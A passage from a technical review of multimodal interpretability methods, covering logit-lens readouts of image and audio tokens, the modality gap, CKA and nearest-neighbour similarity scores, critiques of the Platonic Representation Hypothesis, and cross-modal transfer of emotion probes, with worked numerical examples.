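| Trained linear probe | 55.0 | – | 26.0 |
| Decoder-as-a-Probe | 72.5 | 51.2 | 83.5 |
| The model's own answer | 90.0 | 72.1 | – |

The trained probe was better at naming objects, at 86.8 per cent against 78.7. J measures which changes to the input alter the answer, so moving along its directions should change the answer, which makes the steering result less surprising. The directions are fairly specific, though. In a test on yes-or-no attributes, with steering strengths set to give equal success, they changed the model's name for the object in 4.7 per cent of cases, compared with 16.8 per cent for the trained probe.

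When the readout can choose from the whole vocabulary, it matches the model's answer only about a third of the time. Because the readout approximates how the model reaches its answer, it is poorly suited to finding information that the model encodes but does not use.

### VELens and the source of errors

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, try to measure how often a wrong answer comes from unused information. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in some 6,000 photographs, listing the possible answers in the prompt. Their readout, VELens, starts with the logit lens but uses only the ranking of the words. For image token k at layer l, the score is

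s(k, l) = (number of competing words ranked below the correct one) / (number of competing words)

Suppose a car is yellow and the list has 11 colours. VELens includes four spellings of each colour, which differ in capitals and leading spaces, so the other ten colours have 40 spellings in total. If the highest-ranked spelling of "yellow" is above 32 of these, the score is 0.8, even if thousands of unrelated words rank higher.

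VELens averages the scores over the tokens in the object's bounding box to get one number per layer. A logistic regression, trained with human annotations as labels, then uses these numbers to predict whether the object has the attribute. The table compares its AUC with those of Jiang and colleagues' internal confidence and of linear probes trained on the full activations.

| Model | Readout | Colour | Material | Shape |
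|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | VELens | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | Linear probe | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | Internal confidence | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | VELens | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Linear probe | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Internal confidence | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

VELens clearly beats the linear probes on LLaVA but only barely on Qwen. It needs few labels because it fits only one weight per layer. A version shared across attributes can also score a colour absent from its training data.

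To answer a question about a car's colour, the model must also find the car. The evidence therefore counts as encoded only if a second classifier detects the object too. The best of these classifiers used attention from the object's name in the question to its region of the image. Combined with VELens, it reached an AUC of 0.95 on LLaVA and 0.91 on Qwen.

No such detector is perfect, so its detection rate on wrong answers is only an estimate of μ, the share of errors in which the model encoded the evidence. To bound μ, the team edits the images in two ways. Blurring everything except the object highlights the evidence, and adding noise to the object obscures it. Let D be the detection rate on errors with the original images, H the detection rate after highlighting, and N the rate of non-detection after obscuring. Then

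1 − (1 − D)/N ≤ μ ≤ D/H

The lower bound comes from counting the detector's misses. The evidence is absent in a share 1 − μ of all errors. If the detector misses at least a share N of those errors, then 1 − D ≥ N(1 − μ), which rearranges to the lower bound. The upper bound follows in the same way from D ≥ Hμ.

With hypothetical rates of D = 0.70, H = 0.90 and N = 0.75, the lower bound is 1 − 0.30/0.75 = 0.60 and the upper bound is 0.70/0.90 = 0.78. Between 60 and 78 per cent of the errors would then involve evidence that the model encoded but did not use.

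Veikherman and colleagues estimate this share at 84.4 per cent for LLaVA and 70.0 per cent for Qwen, with lower bounds of 77.5 and 61.0 per cent. The lower bounds assume that when the evidence is truly absent from the model's representations, the detector misses it at least as often as it does after the noise. No one can check this assumption directly. The upper bound needs a similar assumption about highlighting. The published figures imply that N is about 0.69 for LLaVA and 0.77 for Qwen.

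The assumption could fail because noise hides more than the attribute. On a clear picture of a banana, a detector might guess "yellow" from the fruit's identity even if the model had not encoded the colour. Noise also makes the banana harder to recognise, so the detector guesses less often and N comes out too high. If the true rate of non-detection without evidence were only 0.50, the lower bounds would be 69 per cent for LLaVA and 40 per cent for Qwen. The conclusion that most errors involve unused evidence is therefore fairly robust for LLaVA but less so for Qwen.

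The colour labels are another weakness. The study counts beige as white and tan as brown. The classifier can learn these conventions from its training data, but the models are not given them. Some of the evidence counted as "unused" may therefore reflect a difference in colour naming.

An intervention gives some independent support. Multiplying the attention weight on the object's tokens by about 7.4 at every layer, before renormalising, corrected 25.2 per cent of errors where the detector had found evidence and 12 per cent of the others. The difference is in the expected direction, but about three-quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained, so a lack of attention to the object does not explain most of them. The corrections in the other group suggest that the detector misses some evidence, although a few may be lucky guesses.

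### Words at audio tokens

The lens can recover what someone said from the layers of a speech model. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, found transcript words emerging in these layers and showed that speech models need this text information to perform their tasks. Non-speech sounds are a harder test because they contain no words to transcribe.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, applied the lens to the audio tokens of Qwen3-Omni, using 140 clips of speech and other sounds with multiple-choice questions. They scored each option by the best rank its first token reached at any audio position within a band of layers, and counted the best-ranked option as the readout's answer. They then kept the text the same and replaced the clip with another from the same category or with silence. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent, where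 chance is 25.

| Layers | Real clip | Mismatched clip | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 41.0 | 31.8 | 38.0 |
| Middle (17 to 38) | 40.0 | 32.2 | 21.8 |
| Late | 48.9 | 26.3 | 34.7 |

In the early layers, silence scores almost as high as the real clip's 41.0 per cent, so that score alone is not enough evidence that the lens is reading the sound. Because the audio comes before the question, the scores for silence must reflect a general tendency of some words to rank higher than others. In the middle layers, the real clip scores higher than both silence and the mismatched clip. The mismatched clip is the fairer comparison, because silence takes up fewer tokens and so gives each word fewer chances to rank highly.

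The signal is weak in absolute terms. With the real clip, the median rank of the correct answer was 2,297 out of about 152,000 vocabulary items, compared with 5,040 for a mismatched clip and 26,241 for silence. In clips where the lens found the relevant concept in the middle layers, only 4 to 30 per cent of audio positions showed it.

Across 948 clips with English inputs, 52.6 per cent of the top-ranked real words in the middle layers were English and 38.5 per cent were Chinese. At least some of the Chinese words were related to the clip's content. The Chinese word for "music" ranked first somewhere in 30 per cent of music clips but only 6 per cent of other clips. Researchers who look only for English words would therefore miss much of what the lens can show.

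In the most striking example, a clip about a president who had to resign, the lens returned "water" and "gate" at neighbouring positions, along with "scandal", "president" and "Nixon", although the model's own transcription was garbled. Fan and colleagues interpret this as a chain of inference inside the model. They acknowledge that the speaker may have said these words, in which case the lens would only be showing a better transcription than the model wrote. This is also a single example, chosen because it was so clear.

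To test whether the model uses the audio tokens, the team took ten clips that it answered correctly only with the sound. They ran the model without the sound and copied in the audio-token activations from the normal run. Copying the early layers restored all ten correct answers, the middle layers nine, and the late layers none. The lens is most accurate in the late layers, where the audio tokens no longer affect the answer. Because the experiment copied whole activations, it shows that the model uses the audio tokens but not that it uses the particular words the lens finds there.

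### What an unreadable token implies

If the lens finds no relevant word at a token, the information may still be there in a form that the output matrix does not pick out. *Where Does the Sound Go?* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen even at the position where the model produces its answer. The researchers attached five audio encoders in turn to the same language model and found that its multiple-choice accuracy trailed that of linear probes by up to 83 percentage points. When they retrained only the output vectors for the answer letters, average accuracy across six tasks rose by 30 to 42 points, depending on the encoder. As in Ryu and Yanaka's experiment, this amounts to training a linear probe on the last layer, which already contained the information that the original output vectors failed to decode correctly.

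Poor results can also come from the way image and text activations are compared. LatentLens at first seemed to work poorly at some layers of three models, including Qwen2.5-VL-32B. In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues traced this to a few text activations that were the nearest neighbours of most image tokens, whatever the picture showed. After they standardised each feature separately for image and text, about 50 to 80 per cent of tokens were interpretable at each layer.

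Some information doesn't match any single vocabulary token. "Watergate" is not one token in Qwen3-Omni's vocabulary, and no word gives the exact distance between two circles. The information may also be at another token position, as the sparse audio readouts show.

The model may still be able to use an image or audio token even if the output layer, applied directly to it, doesn't produce the expected word. These tokens normally influence the answer through attention, not through the output layer. A missing word is better evidence of missing information when the same readout reliably finds that word in comparable inputs. For example, if the readout usually finds "dog" in pictures of dogs but doesn't find it anywhere in a new picture, that is a reason to doubt a caption that mentions a dog.

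## Measuring similarity between the representations of different modalities

LatentLens can compare an image token directly with stored text activations because both vectors come from the same language model and share its coordinates. Two separately trained networks don't share coordinates. An image encoder might turn a photograph of a dog into 768 numbers, while a language model turns the caption "a dog on a beach" into 4,096. The twelfth number in the first list has no connection with the twelfth in the second, and the lists may also differ in scale and centre, so there is no meaningful distance between them.

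Researchers compare the representation spaces of different modalities in two ways. They can train a map from one space to the other, or they can note which photographs the image encoder places close together and which captions the language model places close together, and check how well the two patterns match. The second method gives one number for a whole dataset. A high number suggests that the two models organise the same scenes in similar ways, as one would expect if both had learned the same concepts. It can't show that a particular state corresponds to a particular word, which grounding requires.

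### The modality gap

Even when training puts two modalities in one space, they tend to stay apart. CLIP learns to give an image and its caption similar vectors, yet Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found its images and captions in two completely separate regions. They named this separation the modality gap and found it in models trained on video, medical images and amino-acid sequences too. To measure it, they scaled every vector to length 1 and subtracted the average text vector from the average image vector:

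Δ = (1/n) Σ x(i) − (1/n) Σ y(i)

In CLIP, Δ has a length of 0.82, on a sphere of radius 1.

Liang and colleagues trace the gap to the random weights that networks start with. A network's outputs tend to point in similar directions, forming a narrow cone. The average cosine similarity between two outputs was 0.47 to 0.56 in three trained encoders and 0.99 in an untrained one, whereas vectors spread evenly in all directions would average zero. Each random start produces a different cone, so the outputs of two encoders are separated before training even if the encoders process identical data. CLIP's training objective then keeps them apart.

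*It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports a simulation that removed the effect of the starting weights and other proposed causes. A gap remained at the end of training, which suggests that the training objective itself causes it. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including mismatched pairs and insufficient training, and notes that narrowing the gap after training can make a model perform worse. According to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), CLIP-style models still have the gap.

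A model can match pictures to captions well in spite of the gap. Suppose every caption vector contains the same offset c. The score of image x with caption y is then

x·(y + c) = x·y + x·c

The last term is the same for every caption, so it doesn't affect which caption scores highest for that image. The offset does matter when a researcher searches images and captions together, because an image's nearest neighbours will mostly be other images.

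A similar separation exists inside language models. In *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, Shukor and Cord (2024) kept the language model Vicuna-7B frozen and trained only the connectors that feed it images, video and sound. At each layer, they averaged the tokens of each input and compared the averages by cosine similarity. Text and perceptual inputs formed different narrow cones, and images, video and sound were also separate from one another. Perceptual tokens had larger norms than text tokens and changed less from layer to layer, as Li and colleagues later found in newer models.

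The similarity between an image's tokens and its caption's tokens increased in the middle layers, and Shukor and Cord interpret this as implicit alignment. The increase alone doesn't show that the representation of a dog picture moves towards that of the word "dog". If all tokens gain a common component in those layers, every cosine similarity goes up, including those between images and the wrong captions.

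They also found that different modalities rely on many of the same weights. The weights most important for one visual question-answering dataset overlapped by 0.69 with those for a second such dataset and by 0.67 with those for an audio captioning dataset, where 1 would mean identical sets. However, the importance measure depends partly on each weight's size, which is the same for every input, so some overlap is guaranteed.

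### CKA and the mutual nearest-neighbour score

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two complete tables of similarities. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, set out the calculation. Let the rows of X be the vectors of n images and the rows of Y the vectors of their n captions. The first step is to compute

K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ

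Entry K(i, j) is the inner product of images i and j, and L(i, j) is the same for their captions. Both tables are n by n, however many numbers each model uses per item. The second step centres each table, which has the same effect as subtracting the average vector from every row of X and Y:

K′ = HKH and L′ = HLH, with H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of n ones. The third step treats the two tables as long vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

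CKA = tr(K′L′) / √(tr(K′K′) · tr(L′L′))

The result runs from 0 to 1.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score uses only the closest items. For each item i, the researcher finds its k nearest neighbours among the images, N(i), and among the captions, M(i), and averages the share that the two sets have in common:

score = (1/n) Σ |N(i) ∩ M(i)| / k

If the two spaces are unrelated, each neighbour in one has a k/(n−1) probability of also being a neighbour in the other, so that is the score expected by chance.

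Six items are enough to work through both scores by hand. Suppose each model places every item at a single point on a line, and k = 2.

| Item | Image position | Caption position | Nearest two images | Nearest two captions | In common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 0 | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 |
| Wolf | 1 | 4 | dog, cat | ambulance, cat | 1 |
| Cat | 3 | 1 | wolf, dog | dog, wolf | 2 |
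| Car | 10 | 10 | truck, ambulance | truck, ambulance | 2 |
| Truck | 12 | 9 | ambulance, car | car, ambulance | 2 |
| Ambulance | 13 | 6 | truck, car | wolf, truck | 1 |

The language model places the wolf near the ambulance, perhaps because both captions mention wailing. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is (2 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 1) / 12 = 0.83, and the score expected by chance is 2/5 = 0.40. With one number per item, CKA is the squared correlation between the two columns of positions, here 0.67.

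CKA doesn't change under rotation, overall scaling or a constant shift, so it can't detect a modality gap. Large distances dominate it. In the example, most of the 0.67 comes from both models placing the animals at one end of the line and the vehicles at the other. The mutual nearest-neighbour score depends only on which items are among the nearest k, not on their distances or order, so moving all three vehicle images a thousand units further from the animals would leave it at 0.83.

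### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Interest in these scores grew when *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data, objectives and modalities are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The same event can produce both a photograph and a sentence, so models that learn how such events are distributed should form similar representations whether they are trained on images or text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects.

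Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why representations converge. First, the more tasks a model has to perform, the fewer representations will work for all of them. Second, larger models are more likely to find a representation that works for all the tasks. Third, deep networks favour simple solutions, which narrows the choice further. They acknowledge that convergence is limited because some information reaches only one sense. Touch, for instance, conveys shape but not colour.

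"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compares 78 vision models with one another. Models that performed well on a wide range of visual tasks had representations more similar to each other than models that performed poorly. To test similarity across modalities, the paper compares vision models' representations of Wikipedia images with the representations of their captions in language models trained only on text. The better a language model was at predicting text, the higher its mutual nearest-neighbour score with the vision models. CLIP's image encoders, which learn from captions, scored higher than the other vision models, and fine-tuning them to classify images lowered their scores.

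Language models with higher similarity scores also did better on tests of common sense and arithmetic. This adds little, because we would expect a stronger language model to do better on such tests regardless of its similarity to vision models.

The scores are low. With k = 10 and 1,024 image-caption pairs, a typical score is 0.135, compared with about 0.01 by chance. On average, fewer than two of the ten neighbours match, so the argument for convergence depends mainly on the upward trend in the scores.

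### Correcting for width and the choice of layers

Larger models can get higher scores for reasons unrelated to what they represent. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two. The first is width, the number of features per vector. With few items and many features, unrelated similarity tables resemble each other by accident. For two independent sets of Gaussian noise with d features each, the expected CKA is roughly

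d / (d + n − 1)

With 1,024 items, this gives 0.43 for 768 features and 0.80 for 4,096. Real activations have correlated features, which lowers these values, but wider models still have a higher baseline. The chance level of the mutual nearest-neighbour score depends only on k and n.

The second is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best pair. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs, while a 24-layer and a 32-layer model give 768. The highest of 768 chance scores tends to exceed the highest of 144.

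Gröger and colleagues correct for both by permutation calibration. They shuffle the captions so that images and captions no longer match, using the same shuffle for every layer, then recompute all the layer pairs and keep the highest score. Repeating this, for instance 200 times, shows what the procedure yields when there is no relationship. If T is the real best score and τ is the threshold that chance exceeds only 5 per cent of the time, the calibrated score is

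max((T − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

A raw CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, and any score below the threshold becomes 0. The method assumes that the items are interchangeable, so if a dataset contains ten photographs of one event, the shuffles have to account for that grouping, as a probe's training and test sets do.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same kind of Wikipedia data. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the mutual nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that counts only short distances showed no alignment after the correction. The researchers conclude that models increasingly match in which items are neighbours but not in how far apart they are, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

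They found the same contrast when they compared video encoders with language models. The neighbour score rose with language-model capability only for the two larger versions of VideoMAE. The smaller versions seemed to limit the match whichever language model they used.

### Larger galleries

The "local" neighbours in these studies are less local than the term suggests, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 items make up about 1 per cent of the collection. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a car. In a small gallery (the collection from which the neighbours come), both models may match it to the same other car because nothing closer is available. In a gallery of millions, the two models' neighbours can both be reasonable but no longer match, because the vision model finds a car in the same pose while the language model finds a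 caption about the same make of car in a different pose.

Koepke and colleagues kept 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as queries and enlarged the gallery to 1 million and then 15 million items. The score at k = 10 between DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Chance also falls as the gallery grows, but it started at only 0.01, so it accounts for little of the drop. With k set to 1 per cent of the gallery's size, the score stayed stable.

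Models of the same modality kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62 in the large galleries, so the score doesn't collapse for every pair of models. The trend that Huh and colleagues reported disappeared at k = 10 with a million items and returned at k = n/100. It holds for broad categories but doesn't appear among close neighbours.

The trend is also weaker for newer language models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 pairs and checked how well the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' scores. When they measured capability by reasoning and knowledge tests, R² was between −1.75 and −0.58, so the line did worse than predicting the newer models' average. With two simpler language benchmarks, R² was 0.30 and 0.49, so the trend partly continued.

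Koepke and colleagues repeated the gallery test with 100,000 video clips and 100,000 sound recordings, pairing a video encoder and an audio encoder with Gemma-2-9B. For both, the score fell as the gallery grew when k was fixed, but stayed stable when k = n/100. Stronger language models had slightly higher scores with video but not with sound. They suggest that the audio captions may be too short to show a trend. These tests covered fewer models and smaller galleries than the image tests.

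### Several captions for one image

All these scores assume a one-to-one match between images and captions, but an image can fit many captions and vice versa. Koepke and colleagues tested the assumption with a dataset in which one part has 11 generated captions per image and the other has 12 generated images per prompt. With several images per prompt, an image's nearest neighbour is often another image from the same prompt, while the prompt's nearest neighbour is a different prompt. The score fell as they added images or captions, even though they counted any item from the right source as a match.

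They treat this drop as a flaw in the score, because it can reflect how densely each modality is sampled as well as how the models organise it. A version of the score that varies k with local density stayed stable.

### Categories and details

To find out what the modalities share, Koepke and colleagues used Gemini to write long captions for ImageNet photographs and compared models with representational similarity analysis (RSA), the rank correlation between two models' lists of pairwise distances. Two vision models from different families had an RSA score of about 0.82. Vision-language pairs reached 51 to 58 per cent of the level of vision pairs on RSA, and 83 to 92 per cent on CKA, which depends mostly on the largest differences. Longer captions raised vision-language similarity up to about 100 to 250 words and then made little difference.

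When the team kept only the three main directions of variation in each space, the RSA score between vision and language was 0.75. Adding the remaining directions lowered it to 0.55. The team concludes that vision and language represent broad categories alike but arrange the details differently, and compares this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each species lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*.

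One of their results fits this account less well. Among images of the same class, which differ only in details, vision-language pairs reached 77 to 85 per cent of the level of vision pairs. This shortfall is smaller than the one for the whole dataset, so the mismatch can't lie only in the details within each class.

### Links and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects to the contrast between local and global structure. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them, so either difference could explain a disagreement between the two.

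You et al. therefore built a global score that ignores distances. For each space, they found the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects every item with the least total length, and then counted the share of links the two trees have in common. In the six-item example, each tree joins neighbouring points on the line. The image tree contains dog–wolf, wolf–cat, cat–car, car–truck and truck–ambulance. The caption tree contains dog–cat, cat–wolf, wolf–ambulance, ambulance–truck and truck–car. The trees have three of five links in common, which gives a score of 0.60, compared with 2/n = 0.33 expected by chance.

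They then made both scores sensitive to distance by giving each shared neighbour or link a weight:

w = exp(−|log D(image) − log D(text)| / τ)

D is the distance between the two items in each space, after rescaling, and τ sets how strict the comparison is. This τ is unrelated to the threshold in permutation calibration. If the distances differ by 10 per cent, the weight is 0.39 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.01, a difference of only 1 per cent reduces the weight to 0.37.

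The team used the same 204 pairings as Gröger and colleagues and calibrated every score. All the pairs were above chance on both scores that ignore distances, and more capable models generally scored higher. The table shows what percentage of each score remained once distances were included.

| Strictness | Nearest neighbours | Spanning tree |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 85.6 | 83.0 |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
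| τ = 0.01 | 5.8 | 5.5 |

Smaller values of τ lower any score with imperfect agreement, so the decline alone is weak evidence. The trend with model capability also flattened, which is stronger evidence. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between items. They found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and text models.

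The spanning tree is partly local, however, because it always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of its links. This helps explain why the tree score and the neighbour score had a correlation of 0.968 across models. The image-text study also used only 1,024 items, so it can't be used to answer the objection about larger galleries.

### Captions that omit much of the scene

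A caption mentions only part of what is in a picture, and two people will mention different parts. According to Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, this lowers measured alignment, and lowers it more for some language models than for others. Kutlu treats the captions of a scene as repeated noisy measurements and splits CKA into three factors:

observed CKA = corrected CKA × image reliability × text reliability

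The reliability of an average over r captions is

A(r) = |B| / |B + W/r|

B is the covariance of the activations between scenes, W is the covariance between captions of the same scene, and the bars denote the size of a matrix. If a language model produces the same vector for all captions of a scene, W is zero and reliability is 1. Reliability falls as the vectors change more with the wording.

The table gives results for DINOv2 with four language models on 3,200 photographs with five captions each. Every model used the same image vectors, so image reliability is 1.

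| Language model | CKA, one caption | CKA, mean of five captions | Text reliability, one caption | Corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.517 | 0.622 | 0.796 | 0.650 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.407 | 0.618 | 0.606 | 0.672 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.283 | 0.549 | 0.439 | 0.642 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 0.190 | 0.428 | 0.346 | 0.547 |

MiniLM-L6, a sentence encoder with only 22 million parameters, has the highest score with one caption. It was trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings, so its lead comes from reliability and disappears after correction. Differences in reliability also affect trends with model size. From the smallest to the largest Pythia model, CKA with one caption fell from 0.438 to 0.407, while corrected CKA rose slightly, from 0.655 to 0.672.

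The corrected figure estimates what averaging unlimited captions would give. In a second test on 5,000 video clips, a prediction from two captions matched the CKA measured with 6 to 18 captions to within 0.004 on average. The errors were larger on the photographs, where the prediction failed a tolerance test that Kutlu had set in advance.

Kutlu also found that two language models had a median CKA of 0.574 when they read the same caption, but 0.193 when they read different captions of the same image. A vision model and a language model can't have this advantage of identical input. It may explain some of the difference that Koepke and colleagues found between same-modality and cross-modal pairs, although they measured the effect of gallery size with neighbour scores, and Kutlu doesn't use those scores to compare same and different captions.

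After correction, Pythia-6.9B's similarity to DINOv2 on photographs was 0.672, close to the 0.679 of the best image encoder from another family. On video clips, the gap was larger (0.546 against 0.684).

The evidence that vision and language models share broad categories is strong, but these results don't show that they share fine detail. Averaging captions removes differences in wording, but also real details that only one person mentioned. It leaves the gist of the scene, which is where Koepke and colleagues also found the closest match. It is still unclear whether the models would share finer structure if captions described it fully, though the limited benefit of long captions suggests that they would not.

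### Choices that change a score

Neighbour scores can depend less on correct image-caption pairing than one might expect. In *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing*, Weng, Martin and colleagues (2026) gave every image the caption of a different but similar image. Two annotators agreed that about 61 per cent of the new captions were wrong. Across 22 models, a neighbour score with k = 50 still kept about three-quarters of its margin over random pairing, whereas the rate at which the models ranked an image's assigned caption first kept only about a tenth.

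In the six-item example, swapping the captions of the dog and the cat leaves the neighbour score at 0.83 and lowers CKA only from 0.67 to 0.63. Swapping the captions of the car and the ambulance raises CKA to 0.85, although both captions are now wrong. In one of the matching problems that Weng and colleagues studied, pairs of items with very similar captions made up 1.7 per cent of all pairs but contributed only 0.26 per cent of CKA. Choosing a retrieval model by its similarity score instead of by validation accuracy lowered accuracy on new data by between 1.3 and 20.4 points.

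The table shows how much each choice can change a result.

| Choice | What changed | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | 80 per cent of captions correct and the rest random, against none correct but all similar | CKA 0.46 against 0.66 | Weng and colleagues |
| Gallery size | 1,024 items to 15 million, k = 1 | Neighbour score 0.058 to 0.001 | Koepke and colleagues |
| k | 1 to 10, with 1,024 items | Neighbour score 0.058 to 0.135 | Koepke and colleagues |
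| Layer | Layer 30 to layer 26 of BLOOM-7B1 | Corrected CKA 0.556 to 0.650 | Kutlu |
| Caption detail | One caption to the mean of five, Pythia-6.9B | Neighbour score 0.118 to 0.211 | Kutlu |
| Null baseline | Before and after calibration | Correlation of Procrustes distance (another global measure) with capability 0.89 to 0.39 | Gröger and colleagues |

Pooling matters as well. Replacing DINOv2's average over patches with its summary token lowered Pythia-6.9B's CKA with one caption from 0.407 to 0.274.

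Corrections can also go wrong if the layer is poorly chosen. At layer 5 of the smallest Pythia model, raw CKA was 0.004 but corrected CKA was 0.919. The representations of captions of the same scene have almost nothing in common at that layer, so the correction divides one number close to zero by another. Kutlu advises against interpreting such values, which is a good reason to report the raw score and the reliability next to any corrected score.

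## Testing whether a direction found in one modality works in another

A transfer test can show whether a model represents a particular concept the same way in text and in images, which similarity scores can't. For example, a researcher can train a probe for joy on the model's activations for sentences, then run it unchanged on the activations for photographs or recordings. If the probe still picks out the joyful ones, the direction it learned from text also encodes joy in the other modality, which is evidence of the correspondence that grounding requires.

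The test requires both modalities to be represented in the same vector space, so it works at one layer of one model but not between separately trained models. Text, images and audio give six transfer tests, from each modality to the other two. Three more tests, one per modality, show how well a probe does when it is trained and tested on the same modality. Transfer can succeed from one modality to another but fail in reverse. For example, a text probe that relies on the word "joyful" will fail on photographs, while a probe trained on photographs can't rely on that word and may work on sentences.

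### What a constant offset does to a probe

A probe can also fail because of the modality gap, even if the concept has the same direction in both modalities. Suppose each activation has two numbers:

| Input | Activation | After centring each modality |
|---|---|---|
| Joyful sentence | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Sad sentence | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Joyful photograph | (4, 2) | (1, 0) |
| Sad photograph | (2, 2) | (−1, 0) |

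Going from sad to joyful adds (2, 0) in both modalities. A probe trained on the sentences answers "joyful" when the first number is above zero, so it calls both photographs joyful and scores 50 per cent. With c as the offset between modalities, here (3, 2), the probe computes

w·(h + c) + b = (w·h + b) + w·c

The last term is 3 for every photograph, so it doesn't change their ranking, just as the offset in CLIP's captions doesn't. An AUC calculated on the photographs alone would therefore still be perfect. With more than two classes, each class has its own weights and constant, so the offset can push every photograph towards the same class.

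An offset of (0, 2) would do no harm because it is orthogonal to w. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023) proves a more general result. A linear model fitted to one modality by least squares transfers without loss if the gap is the same vector for every image-caption pair and is orthogonal to the variation among the features, and if the features average zero in the directions orthogonal to the gap. Real gaps meet these conditions only approximately. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) reports that the gap is not completely orthogonal to the variation within each modality, and its method removes the overlapping part before shifting one modality towards the other.

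Centring subtracts each modality's own average, (0, 0) for the sentences and (3, 2) for the photographs, and this fully repairs the example. It needs no labels for the photographs, but it assumes a similar mix of classes in both modalities. If 90 per cent of the photographs were joyful, their average would be (3.8, 2), and a joyful photograph's first number would be 0.2 after centring instead of 1, so a little noise could push it across the boundary. Centring also cannot help if the concept has a different direction in images. If joyful photographs were at (3, 3) and sad ones at (3, 1), the centred activations would differ only in the second number, which this probe does not use.

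Training a probe to tell images from text is one way to check whether an offset remains. In *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2026), such a probe perfectly separated image tokens from caption tokens at the input to the language model. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) uses the same check on CLIP and also finds perfect separation when the vectors are unchanged. Centring makes perfect linear separation impossible on the data used to compute the averages, because two groups with the same average can't lie entirely on opposite sides of a flat boundary. The modalities can still differ in spread after centring.

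Whitening each modality gives equal variance to all the directions in which its activations vary. Without it, a joy probe trained on sentences might give a small weight to a feature that hardly varies in text. If that feature tracks brightness and varies enormously in photographs, it can affect the probe's output more than joy does. However, whitened data stay white under any rotation, so whitening text and images separately doesn't guarantee that their axes match. Whitening also needs plenty of data, since 125 activations can vary in at most 124 directions, however many features each one has.

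### Emotion in text, speech and pictures

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, ran all six transfer tests on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Their dataset had 375 samples, 25 for each combination of five emotions (anger, calm, fear, joy and sadness) and three modalities. They averaged each input's activations over its tokens, whitened the averages and trained a linear probe on each modality separately.

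Transfer accuracy was above the chance level of 0.20 for all six source-target pairs. It was highest when the target was text, at 0.558 from audio and 0.568 from images. With only 125 sentences to classify, each of these two figures is uncertain by about nine points either way. Both are still clearly above chance, but the difference between them amounts to about one sentence.

Wang and colleagues centered and whitened the test modality using the training modality's statistics, so the offset between the two remained. Whitening may even have enlarged the offset, because it stretches directions in which the training modality hardly varies. It is impressive that the probes worked without any adjustment to the new modality, but their scores may understate how similar the emotion directions are.

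The same problem affects the control for domain shift, the accuracy lost when a probe moves to a new dataset in the same modality. Accuracy fell by 16.49 points between two text collections, ISEAR and DailyDialog. It fell a further 26.09 points when the modality changed, so ordinary differences between datasets don't seem to explain the whole loss. But some of those 26 points could come from the offset rather than from different emotion directions. A single pair of text collections also gives only a rough idea of how much datasets differ.

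The shared information seems to be mainly valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). When the team removed these two axes, five-way transfer fell from 0.558 to 0.176, slightly below chance. They also point out that transfer scores were higher for valence alone (0.853) and arousal alone (0.696) than for the five emotions. But if valence and arousal are two-way choices, chance is 0.50, and arousal covers 39 per cent of the distance from chance to a perfect score, compared with 45 per cent for the five emotions, so only valence is clearly easier to transfer. The pattern replicated only partially in a second model, Phi-4-Multimodal.

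The audio result still needs to be checked with the synthetic readings that Peng and colleagues used to separate words from voice. If the speakers' words expressed the emotion, a probe could transfer to text through the words, without using the tone of voice.

### The layer that reads best and the layer that steers best

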